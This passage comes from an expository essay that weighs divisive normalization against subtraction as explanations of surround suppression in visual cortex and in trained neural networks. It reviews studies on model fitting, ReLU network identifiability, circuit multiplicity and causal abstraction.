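R = ca / √(σ² + c²a²f)

If σ is zero, contrast cancels out and R = 1/√f. Making the grating eight times as wide then cuts the response to an eighth at every contrast. As in the 2018 normalization model, the reversal requires an excitatory drive that grows with size and a σ that dominates the divisor only at low contrast. Ren and colleagues describe σ as shifting a unit's response from linear to highly saturated, and found that combining it with a penalty on large activations usually improved image classification.

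| Operation on a new image | What happens to the size curve when contrast falls |
|---|---|
| Negative weights, no biases | It shrinks but keeps its shape |
| Negative weights with biases | Its shape can change |
| Batch normalization at test time | Its shape can change only through biases, including the added constant |
| Layer normalization with σ = 0, directly after weights with no biases | It does not change at all |
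| Division with a suitable σ | Its shape can change |

The reversal is possible in two rows without division and in one with it. It can therefore rule out some simple networks, but it can't show that a network uses division.

A more informative experiment might be to place a grating far from the unit being measured. In layer normalization, every unit in the layer contributes to the divisor, so the grating can weaken the measured unit even if no chain of weights connects the two. Negative weights in a convolutional network can suppress the unit only from within the area that its chain of small filters reaches. Suppression from beyond that area would therefore point to an operation that covers the whole image, although this could be attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another.

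### Subtractive and divisive networks fitted to mouse cortex

The most direct comparison of the two mechanisms in networks is in *Inhibition benefits neural system identification* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fitted networks to recordings from the visual cortex of two mice viewing static natural images, with 161 usable neurons in one mouse and 91 in the other. They used 4,000 images for training and 400 for tuning the networks, and tested predictions on 79 more, each of which the mice had seen ten times.

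The baseline network had two convolutional layers and a final layer that converted their output into predicted responses. The other networks added a module after the first layer. It took each channel's map of activity, C, and blurred it over a 5-by-5 window to give a surround signal, S. One version subtracted the surround and the other divided by it:

subtractive module: C − αS

divisive module: C / (S + σ)

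The second line shows the divisive module at the start of training, with σ = 10. Training could adjust σ, the weights on C and S, and an offset. In the subtractive module, α started at 1. The researchers trained each network ten times from different random starting points.

The "no inhibition" baseline could already subtract, because its weights could be negative. The subtractive module is linear and feeds directly into another linear filter, so the two act as one larger filter. In the second layer, this turns the 7-by-7 filters into 11-by-11 filters of a restricted kind. The module makes a particular form of subtraction easier to learn and extends it over a larger area, but does not introduce a new kind of computation.

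All three networks predicted the neurons' responses about equally well. The subtractive network's predictions correlated slightly better with the recordings than the baseline's (p = 0.008), while the divisive network's did not differ significantly from the baseline's (p = 0.168). Results from the second mouse were similar. When the researchers added the modules to networks with batch normalization, however, subtraction lowered the correlation (p = 0.012). Prediction accuracy therefore did not consistently favor either mechanism.

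To measure surround suppression, Deng and colleagues found the striped patch that most excited each model neuron and varied the patch's size. They counted a neuron as suppressed if its response to the largest patch was more than 10 percent below its peak. The subtractive network had more suppressed neurons than the divisive network, and the baseline had the fewest. Both modules also increased the number of suppressed neurons in networks with batch normalization. With layer normalization, both strengthened suppression, but with group normalization only the divisive module did.

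So both mechanisms produce the effect, and which one produces more of it depends on the rest of the network. The comparison between them is also less even than it looks, because of the value of σ. When σ is much larger than S:

C / (S + σ) ≈ C/σ − CS/σ²

The first term only rescales C, and the second is a small correction. With σ = 10, raising S from 0 to 1 lowers the module's output by only 9 percent. The subtractive module starts out with much stronger suppression, because with α = 1 its output is zero wherever activity is uniform across the window.

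The training settings made it harder to close this gap. Deng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.02 for α and 0.0002 for everything else, including σ. Under their training method, a parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, so lowering σ from 10 to 1 would take about 45,000 steps in the same direction. With 4,000 images and at most 200 passes through them, training could include that many steps only if each used fewer than about 18 images. The network could instead increase S by strengthening its first-layer filters, but the training penalised large weights. The divisive network may therefore show less suppression because it remained close to linear, rather than because division is worse at producing suppression. Comparing the trained value of σ with typical values of S would settle this.

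The size curves also can't show whether the effect of size in these networks reverses with contrast, because the suppression measure uses each neuron's best contrast. The search for the best patch covered eight sizes and six contrasts, so the same simulations could provide the missing curves. Other studies have the same limitation. *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction* tested size at 30 percent contrast, a value chosen partly because it brought average suppression closest to that of recorded neurons, so the match in suppression strength is weak evidence that the networks resemble cortex.

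### Cross-orientation inhibition and sparsity

Deng and colleagues also tested cross-orientation inhibition, in which a neuron responds less to its preferred stripes when stripes at right angles are laid over them. Physiologists have often explained this by divisive normalization. The detailed results were mixed, although Deng and colleagues summarise them as showing no benefit from either module. The share of neurons showing the effect was higher in the divisive network than in the baseline (p = 0.016). It was lower in the subtractive network, though not significantly (p = 0.059). With group normalization, subtraction increased the share (p = 0.020).

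Batch normalization alone also raised the share (p = 0.010). At test time it only applies a fixed scale and shift, so it could not have divided the response by the activity evoked by the added stripes. It must have raised the share by changing what the rest of the network learned. A researcher who saw only the response curves might have concluded that the network normalized each image.

The two modules differed most clearly in sparsity, the degree to which a few large values stand out among many near zero. One measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when a few make up nearly all of the total. Compared with the baseline, subtraction raised the coefficient for the first layer's weights by 0.13 and division lowered it by 0.17. For each channel's activity across the test images, subtraction instead lowered the coefficient by 0.18 and division raised it by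 0.07. Division also made the activity within each image sparser, while subtraction had a clear effect there on only one of three measures.

These differences could help identify the module in a network, but they are less useful in a brain. Deng and colleagues note that the sparsity of weights would be hard to check in an animal. We also don't know whether the pattern would hold with a different σ or learning rate.

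### Learning the normalization pool

In an earlier study, Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021), in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, gave a network an explicit division and let it learn which signals to divide by. They fitted it to 166 neurons in V1 of two monkeys. Each of 32 filters produced a rectified response, y, and the network normalized filter l by a weighted sum over all the filters at the same position:

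zₗ = yₗⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ pₖₗ yₖⁿ)

The network learned the filters, the exponents n (which could differ between filters), the constants and the weights pₖₗ. It explained 49.6 percent of the variance that a perfect model could explain. The same network without the division explained 46.6 percent, and a three-layer convolutional network without explicit division explained 52.3 percent.

The improvement from 46.6 to 49.6 percent is good evidence that something like division helps to predict these neurons, though the best predictive model had no division step. About half the model neurons in the divisive network showed cross-orientation inhibition. Fewer did in the three-layer network, and the simplest network showed almost none. Burg and colleagues think the deeper layers were approximating division.

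The advantage of the divisive network was that Burg and colleagues could interpret it. In textbook models, filters of all orientations usually contribute equally to the divisor. In the fitted network, filters with similar orientations contributed 1.5 times as much as those with dissimilar ones. When the researchers forced all the weights for a given filter to be equal, the variance explained fell to 48.9 percent. This finding depends on assuming division, but that assumption let them address a question they could not answer directly with the more accurate network.

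The divisive network showed almost no surround suppression. Even a grating that filled the whole image lowered the average response by only 1.6 percent. The images shown to the monkeys covered about one degree before fading out, and each lasted 60 milliseconds, so the recordings contained little information about surrounds. When Burg and colleagues let the divisor include a wider area, the network's predictions got worse. A flat size curve therefore does not show that a network lacks division, because the division may pool signals only from within the receptive field.

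The results so far can be set side by side:

| Network | Divides by the current image's activity? | Surround suppression | Cross-orientation inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burg and colleagues, divisive | Yes | Almost none | About half of neurons |
| Burg and colleagues, three layers | No | Almost none | Yes, in fewer neurons |
| Deng and colleagues, baseline | No | Fewest neurons | Present |
| Deng and colleagues, subtractive | No | Most neurons | Fewer than baseline, not significantly |
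| Deng and colleagues, divisive | Yes | More than baseline | More than baseline |

Neither effect is a reliable sign of division. Surround suppression seems to depend at least as much on the training data as on the arithmetic.

### Networks trained to recognise objects

The networks above learned from neural recordings, so they might have copied suppression from the data. Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023), in *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, studied versions of AlexNet and VGG16 that had no divisive normalization and were trained only to classify photographs. Both networks developed surround suppression, which was usually strongest when the surround's stripes had the same orientation as the centre's, as in V1. Most units in untrained networks showed almost no suppression, so the architecture alone was not enough to produce it.

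In V1, the most suppressive surround tends to match the centre's orientation even when the neuron doesn't prefer that orientation. Earlier successful models explained this with nonlinear interactions such as division. Pan and colleagues found the same behaviour in VGG16's later layers and showed how two layers can produce it by subtraction.

In their example, one first-layer unit prefers vertical stripes and another prefers horizontal ones (these orientations are only illustrative). Each responds with 1 to its preferred stripes in the centre, and the same stripes in the surround subtract 0.8. A second-layer unit adds the two outputs, giving more weight to the vertical unit. When the centre has horizontal stripes, a vertical surround has no effect because the vertical unit's output is already zero. A horizontal surround cuts the horizontal unit's output from 1 to 0.2, so the second-layer unit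 loses 80 percent of its response. The surround that matches the centre therefore suppresses the second-layer unit most, even though no unit performs division.

Pan and colleagues also ran a version of the physiologists' disc-and-ring test for division, with the surround at full contrast. Subtraction usually fitted the units better than division, especially in early layers, but the researchers still rejected a purely subtractive description. This is a useful check on the test because the networks' construction is known. Stacked layers of subtraction and rectification can produce responses that a simple subtraction doesn't fit, so a similar result in cortex would not by itself show that neurons divide.

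The networks resembled the brain much less in their responses to contrast. Lowering the contrast to 17 percent of its normal value did not consistently produce the shift towards larger preferred sizes seen in V1. Only one layer of VGG16 showed a significant shift in the expected direction, and some later layers shifted the opposite way. Pan and colleagues suggest that the networks lack the saturating responses that division could provide. That fits the calculation above, in which contrast can change the shape of the size curve in a network without division only through the network's biases. Training a network to classify photographs may do little to push those biases towards values that make preferred size increase at low contrast.

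This is the closest published test to the size and contrast experiment on a trained network, although it used static gratings and measured responses, not direction judgements. It also shows that a size curve at one contrast is not enough, because these networks resemble V1 neurons at full contrast but differ from them at lower contrast.

Deliberately adding a mechanism does not always have the expected effect either. Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, added subtractive or divisive modules to ResNet50, another network that classifies photographs. They scored how closely each version's surround effects matched those of monkey V1. The unmodified network scored 0.820, the subtractive one 0.773 and the divisive one 0.860.

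This need not contradict Deng and colleagues, whose subtractive network showed the most suppression. The score measures similarity to V1, so a network can lose points for too much suppression as well as too little. The divisive score varied considerably across three training runs (standard deviation 0.070), so its advantage over the unmodified network is uncertain. The divisive network also predicted V1 responses slightly worse than the unmodified one (0.271 versus 0.295), which shows that a network can score higher on one measure of similarity to V1 while scoring lower on another.

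When designers do build a suitable form of division into a network, its size and contrast curves reveal less about what it learned from training. *Image Segmentation via Divisive Normalization* (2024) describes a network that was trained to segment images and learned to adjust its response to each pixel according to the surrounding pixels. The paper attributes this partly to a layer whose formula made the behaviour easy to learn.

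### Recovering a known architecture

Han and colleagues tested the optimistic view by replacing the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. They recorded 3,000 units per layer from this target network as it processed 3,200 images of synthetic objects, then checked which of six candidate networks best predicted those units' responses. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target. The recordings had no noise, and all the networks had learned from the same photographs, so the test was easier than any possible with a brain.

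For most layers the correct architecture scored highest, but for several layers in three of the target networks a different architecture did. Some layers of ResNet18, a feedforward network, scored as most similar to CORnet-S, a recurrent one. A researcher using these scores would have inferred recurrent connections that were not there. With a second method, which compares how two networks represent a whole set of images, the correct architecture scored highest each time, though sometimes by a small margin.

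The researchers then asked whether they could use the scores to identify a general type of architecture when the exact one was missing from the candidates. This test is closer to neuroscience, where nobody expects a candidate network to match the brain in every detail. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 networks based on attention. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and for many layers their averages did not differ significantly.

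Surround suppression would not have reliably separated these two groups either. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2024) tested two networks fitted to neural responses, one with attention and one without, using gratings of increasing size, and reports surround suppression in its model neurons.

Han and colleagues found that using more natural images and measuring every unit each improved identification. They recommended designing stimuli for which rival architectures predict different responses, instead of measuring overall fit to a large set of images. Gratings that vary in size and contrast could be such stimuli, but only for mechanisms that predict different size and contrast curves.

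*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used an automated search, guided by a language model, to model a simulated zebrafish with a known neural circuit. The search found models that predicted held-out data extremely well but failed on unfamiliar kinds of stimuli. Information about the circuit's structure helped the search recover the mechanism. The paper recommends using known wiring to constrain models of real brains, and testing them on stimuli unlike those used for fitting. A network fitted to natural images and used to study division should therefore also be tested on whether it predicts responses to centres and surrounds with separately controlled contrasts.

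### Motion networks

None of these studies tested a network on the direction of a moving grating, but researchers have tested several motion-processing networks with stimuli from perception experiments. In *But Still It Moves* (2020), Rideaux and Welchman trained a network called MotionNet on moving images to classify velocity. It reproduced several properties of MT neurons and of human motion perception, many of which they trace to the statistics of natural images, including a relationship between speed and contrast. In a follow-up, *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains* (2021), the network also reproduced the direction of reverse-phi motion, an illusion in which a pattern that flips between light and dark as it moves appears to go backwards.

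Other tests have found less agreement. PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of a video, had seemed to reproduce some motion illusions in still images. *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (2023) tested it with bars that change gradually in colour and brightness. PredNet always predicted motion towards the end with higher contrast, whereas people see motion towards the darker end whatever its contrast, so the network's earlier success did not mean that it shared the human mechanism.

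*Object segmentation from common fate* (2024) reports that a network using motion energy, a standard model of how neurons detect direction, generalised to random-dot patterns much as people do. *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* (2026) extends the tests of illusory motion to newer networks. But nobody appears to have run the size and contrast task on a trained motion network, so it is unknown whether such networks need longer to judge large, high-contrast gratings, and whether the effect reverses at low contrast.

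To represent the shortest flash in Schallmo and colleagues' task, a network would need video at about 150 frames per second, five times the ordinary rate of 30. It would also need noise, because a network without noise gives the same answer every time it is shown a particular grating. There would then be no duration at which it is right on 80 percent of repeated trials. The experimenter would have to decide whether to add noise to every frame or only at the decision, because that choice determines the linking rule.

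A useful experiment would be to train four versions of the same motion network that differ only in their normalization: none, batch, layer, or local division with a learned σ. The calculations above suggest that plain layer normalization would tend to produce suppression even at low contrast, while local division could produce the reversal. The versions with batch normalization or no normalization would need suitable biases to produce it. If all four showed the reversal after training, the reversal would be a poor guide to mechanism, even among otherwise identical networks. If only the version with local division showed it, the reversal would be better evidence for division in these networks than any published size curve.

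## What access to a network's weights and units adds

Comparing those four networks by their thresholds alone would treat each one the way psychologists treat an observer, using only its answers to gratings. A researcher who has the network itself can run it on as many images as they like and get answers without noise. They know its architecture (how many layers and units it has and how they connect) and can read every weight. They can also set a single unit to a chosen value and leave the rest alone, whereas a drug like lorazepam changes inhibition all over the brain.

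Access to a network's weights and units removes some of the limits of psychophysics, but people can agree on every weight and still disagree about how the network suppresses large gratings.

### What exact answers can show

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the simple unit described earlier whose output is never below zero. If a network contains only ReLUs and weighted sums, its response to rising contrast consists of straight pieces, with a corner wherever a unit switches on or off.

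Division gives a curve instead. For example, if R = c / (0.2 + c), the responses at contrasts of 50, 51 and 52 percent are 0.71429, 0.71831 and 0.72222, so the second step is about 3 percent smaller than the first. In a ReLU network the two steps would be equal unless a unit switched on or off within this range. Three queries to a noise-free network are enough to detect this difference, which is too small for any experiment on people to detect.

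This check is most useful when researchers can query a network but cannot inspect its weights and units. A curve does not prove division, because some common activation functions are also curved. But the check shows that part of the difficulty in psychophysics comes from noise and disappears when the noise is absent.

### When the outputs fix the weights

Could exact answers reveal the whole network? Some ambiguity always remains, as a network with two hidden units shows. Let x₁ be the input from the centre of an image and x₂ the input from the surround:

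y = max(0, x₁) − 3 · max(0, x₂ − 1)

Swapping the two hidden units, along with their connections, changes nothing. This is the permutation symmetry. The scaling symmetry lets us double the weight and bias going into the surround unit if we halve the weight coming out:

y = max(0, x₁) − 1.5 · max(0, 2x₂ − 2)

When x₂ = 3, both versions subtract 6, and they agree for every other input too. No experiment on inputs and outputs can therefore determine whether the surround unit responds weakly through a strong connection or strongly through a weak one. Psychophysics has a similar problem, since doubling both the neural response and the criterion leaves every threshold unchanged. The ambiguity matters little in this example because the amount of suppression is the same either way.

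When fully connected, this small network has nine weights and biases. Scaling removes one degree of freedom for each of the two hidden units, so the function can vary in only seven independent ways. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that the same count, parameters minus hidden units, holds for every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two units in its input layer and in each hidden layer.

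A ReLU network's function sometimes determines its weights up to permutation and scaling. In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* (2020), Phuong and Lampert constructed such a network for every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output. Almost any other network of the same architecture that computes the same function has the same weights, up to these two symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar have now shown that such networks also exist for more general architectures, contrary to Phuong and Lampert's conjecture, and that a whole region of weight settings has this property in each architecture they cover.

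The weights of a ReLU network affect where its function folds, because each ReLU creates a fold along the inputs where it switches on. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, use these folds to recover a network from its outputs. Folds from the first layer are straight. A fold from a later layer bends where it crosses an earlier one, because the earlier unit's switching changes the input to the later unit. The weight between the two units can be calculated from the size of the bend. The method works if the folds of every connected pair of units cross and each fold marks a real change in the function. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, to very high accuracy.

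This would be much harder to do with a motion network. The method does not cover pooling layers, which many vision networks use to combine neighbouring responses. It also fails if the outputs contain noise, but a network needs noise to have a duration threshold.

Gratings are also too narrow a set of stimuli to determine a network's weights. Phuong and Lampert's theorem assumes we know the network's output for every input in some region of input space. For images of 100 by 100 pixels, that space has 10,000 dimensions, but gratings that differ only in size and contrast form a two-dimensional set within it. Two networks could respond identically to every such grating and have quite different weights.

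Some networks have further ambiguities, called hidden symmetries. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several ways they arise. For example, if two units in neighbouring layers are never active for the same image, the weight between them can change slightly without affecting the output. In experiments on randomly initialised networks, hidden symmetries became more common with depth and rarer as the layers and the input grew wider together. Vision networks are usually deep and wide, with large inputs, so it's hard to guess how common hidden symmetries are in them. Grillo and Montúfar add that a network can have redundancy even when no unit can be removed without changing the function.

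### When the architecture is unknown

The ambiguity gets worse if we do not know the architecture. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a simple example of two networks that agree for every input x:

max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Both sides equal 0 for negative x, x between 0 and 1, and 1 for larger x, much like a response that saturates as contrast increases. The network on the left has two hidden layers and the one on the right has one.

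A physiologist would describe them differently. On the left, x silences a unit that had been inhibiting the output, which is disinhibition. On the right, x excites the output directly, and a second unit with a higher threshold starts to inhibit the output once x passes 1. Measuring the curve more accurately would not help us choose between these descriptions.

Zhang and Bölcskei give a complete set of rules for turning one ReLU network into any other that computes the same function, apart from some degenerate cases. This is consistent with Rolnick and Körding, whose method can recover an unknown architecture when the folds cross. In the example, the input is a single number, so each fold is a point and the two cannot cross.

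Neuroscientists face this problem because they know only part of the brain's wiring. Someone studying their own network can look up its architecture and weights, so they don't have this problem, but they still have to determine whether the weights are enough to establish the right explanation.

### Several circuits in one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough for them to list its possible explanations. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

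The first step was to search for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed. The search found 85 that made no errors. The second step was to label the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in every way consistent with the units' activity. This produced about 536 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those units' activity with their activity on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways of matching them to the network.

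These criteria are lenient because they count any circuit that can do the task alone, even if the intact network does not depend on it. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so many different combinations of gates can produce the correct output for all of them, in the same way that many models can fit six thresholds. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four.

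By contrast, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Something similar could easily happen with spatial suppression. Suppose a large grating can lower a unit's response through two routes in the network, and either route alone is enough to produce the usual size curve. If one researcher isolates the first route and another isolates the second, each will have found a working circuit without showing how much it contributes when both are present.

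*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are not unique in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to toy models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are consistent but look much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but not consistent.

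*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) recovered circuits in vision transformers, which process images using attention, by tracing the connections responsible for recognising each class of object. Researchers could then use the circuits to steer the network, which is good evidence that the connections matter, though another circuit might have worked as well.

### Matching an algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues' method of swapping activity between inputs belongs to an approach called causal abstraction. In this approach, an algorithm counts as an explanation of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network, which is a stricter standard than matching outputs. Researchers have to decide which activity corresponds to each step, and a step may be spread over many units. They therefore train an alignment map, a function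 that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables and back.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if there is no limit on the map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. The most important assumption is that each layer keeps all the information about the input. A powerful enough map can then compute the algorithm's variables from that information, whether or not the network computes them.

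Experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one task, a language model reads about two people and must identify which one is receiving something. Of the four models tested, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet a flexible map matched the algorithm to models of every size, and it scored 100 percent on untrained models with random weights. On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, flexible maps scored over 80 percent on small networks with random weights.

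A search for division could also mistake division in the map for division in the network. Most early layers of a vision network preserve nearly everything about a grating, so a flexible map could extract an excitatory drive and a suppressive drive from them. Changing those "drives" might then alter the output just as the normalization formula predicts, even if the network itself doesn't divide. Normalization models are similarly too flexible when theorists choose a new normalization weight for every stimulus, because they can then fit almost any response.

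### Three replies

Many researchers respond by allowing only linear maps, in which each variable corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps followed the language model's performance during training more closely than less restricted maps did. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can perform part of the computation.

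*Parasite Features* (2026) reports a clear case of this, in which a linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar debate in neuroscience, where researchers usually relate brain activity to models by linear regression, and critics have called linear maps both too permissive and too restrictive.

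A second reply is to require that an explanation predict the effects of interventions that were not used to fit it. Like testing a model on held-out data, this can expose a bad map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it did badly. If a map is said to find a divisor, it should likewise work for sizes, contrasts and orientations that were not used to fit it. But even exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

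The third reply is to accept that several descriptions can be valid. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different entities but make identical predictions. If an explanation lets us predict and control a network, perhaps it doesn't have to be the only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests the related but more modest aim of asking whether different methods arrive at equivalent descriptions, without assuming that one of them is true.

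This is reasonable when the descriptions are equivalent. Any division can be rewritten as a subtraction whose size depends on the excitation, so arguing over which form is correct would be pointless. But researchers have to check that the descriptions are equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Descriptions that predict different results for some intervention cannot all be right, so it is useful to look for such an intervention.

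### Slope or offset

For division and ordinary subtraction, the two formulas suggest one:

R = E / (S + σ)

R = E − kS

Hold the input from the centre, E, at a fixed value, raise the activity of the surround pool, S, and record how far the response falls. Then do the same with a stronger centre input. Under division the fall grows in proportion to E, while under subtraction it stays the same. With σ = 1 and k = 2, raising S from 0 to 1 has these effects:

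| Centre input | Response with S = 0 | Response with S = 1, division | Response with S = 1, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

If we plot the response against the centre input, division halves the slope and subtraction shifts the line down by 2. Physiologists look for the same difference with discs and rings, but they control only the contrasts on a screen and must assume that each contrast affects a single drive. In a network, researchers can set the drives directly. They can also read a unit's total input before its activation function, so they can distinguish a subtraction followed by a power law from a division.

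For a single ReLU the result is a foregone conclusion, because the unit adds its inputs by design. The test becomes informative when several layers lie between the drives and the response, and then it needs more care. Consider two ReLUs that feed a third unit:

R = max(0, E − S) + max(0, E − 3S)

With S = 1, the response is 2E − 4 once E reaches 3. With S = 2, it is E − 2 for any E between 2 and 6, because the surround has silenced one of the two ReLUs. The second expression is exactly half the first, so anyone who tested only centre inputs from 3 to 6 would conclude that the surround divides by two. At E = 8 the responses are 12 and 8, a ratio of only 1.5.

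Small steps in S give a better test. While the same ReLUs stay on, the slope is constant, so it changes only in jumps, when a ReLU switches on or off. Under division, the slope is 1 / (S + σ), so it falls a little with every step, and its reciprocal rises in a straight line from σ at S = 0. This straight line also distinguishes division from other changes of slope, such as those attention can produce. If σ is much larger than S, the unit divides by a nearly constant amount and the slope barely changes, as may be the case in Deng and colleagues' divisive network.

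The values of S should come from activity that real images produce, because setting the pool to zero, though easier, can put the network in a state that no image would cause. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs.

A larger grating might also suppress the unit by weakening its centre input. To check, the researcher enlarges the grating while holding that input at its value for the small grating. If the suppression disappears, the unit was losing excitation, and the researcher has to look for a division or subtraction in an earlier layer.

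| Reading | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The pool divides | The slope falls smoothly as S rises, and its reciprocal follows a straight line | The slope stays constant or changes only when units switch on or off |
| The pool subtracts | The line shifts down and keeps its slope | The slope changes while the same units stay on |
| The unit loses excitation | Suppression disappears when the centre input is held fixed | Suppression survives with the centre input held fixed |

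Mixed results are possible. Layer normalization, for example, can change both the offset and the slope.

### From the unit to the threshold

Even if a network contains units that divide, they may not be why it is slow to judge large gratings. A researcher can test this by showing a large, high-contrast grating while fixing the divisor at its value for a small one, and measuring the duration threshold again. In the 2018 normalization model, this would cut the threshold for the largest grating from 103 milliseconds to about 10, because the excitatory drive is nearly five times as strong for the largest grating as for the smallest. If a trained network's threshold hardly changed, division in those units would be a poor explanation of its spatial suppression.

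Even then, a second route might compensate when the first is blocked, so the researcher would need to block each route separately and then both together. If the threshold stays high when either route is blocked but falls when both are, each route alone is enough to keep it high, and neither is the single cause.
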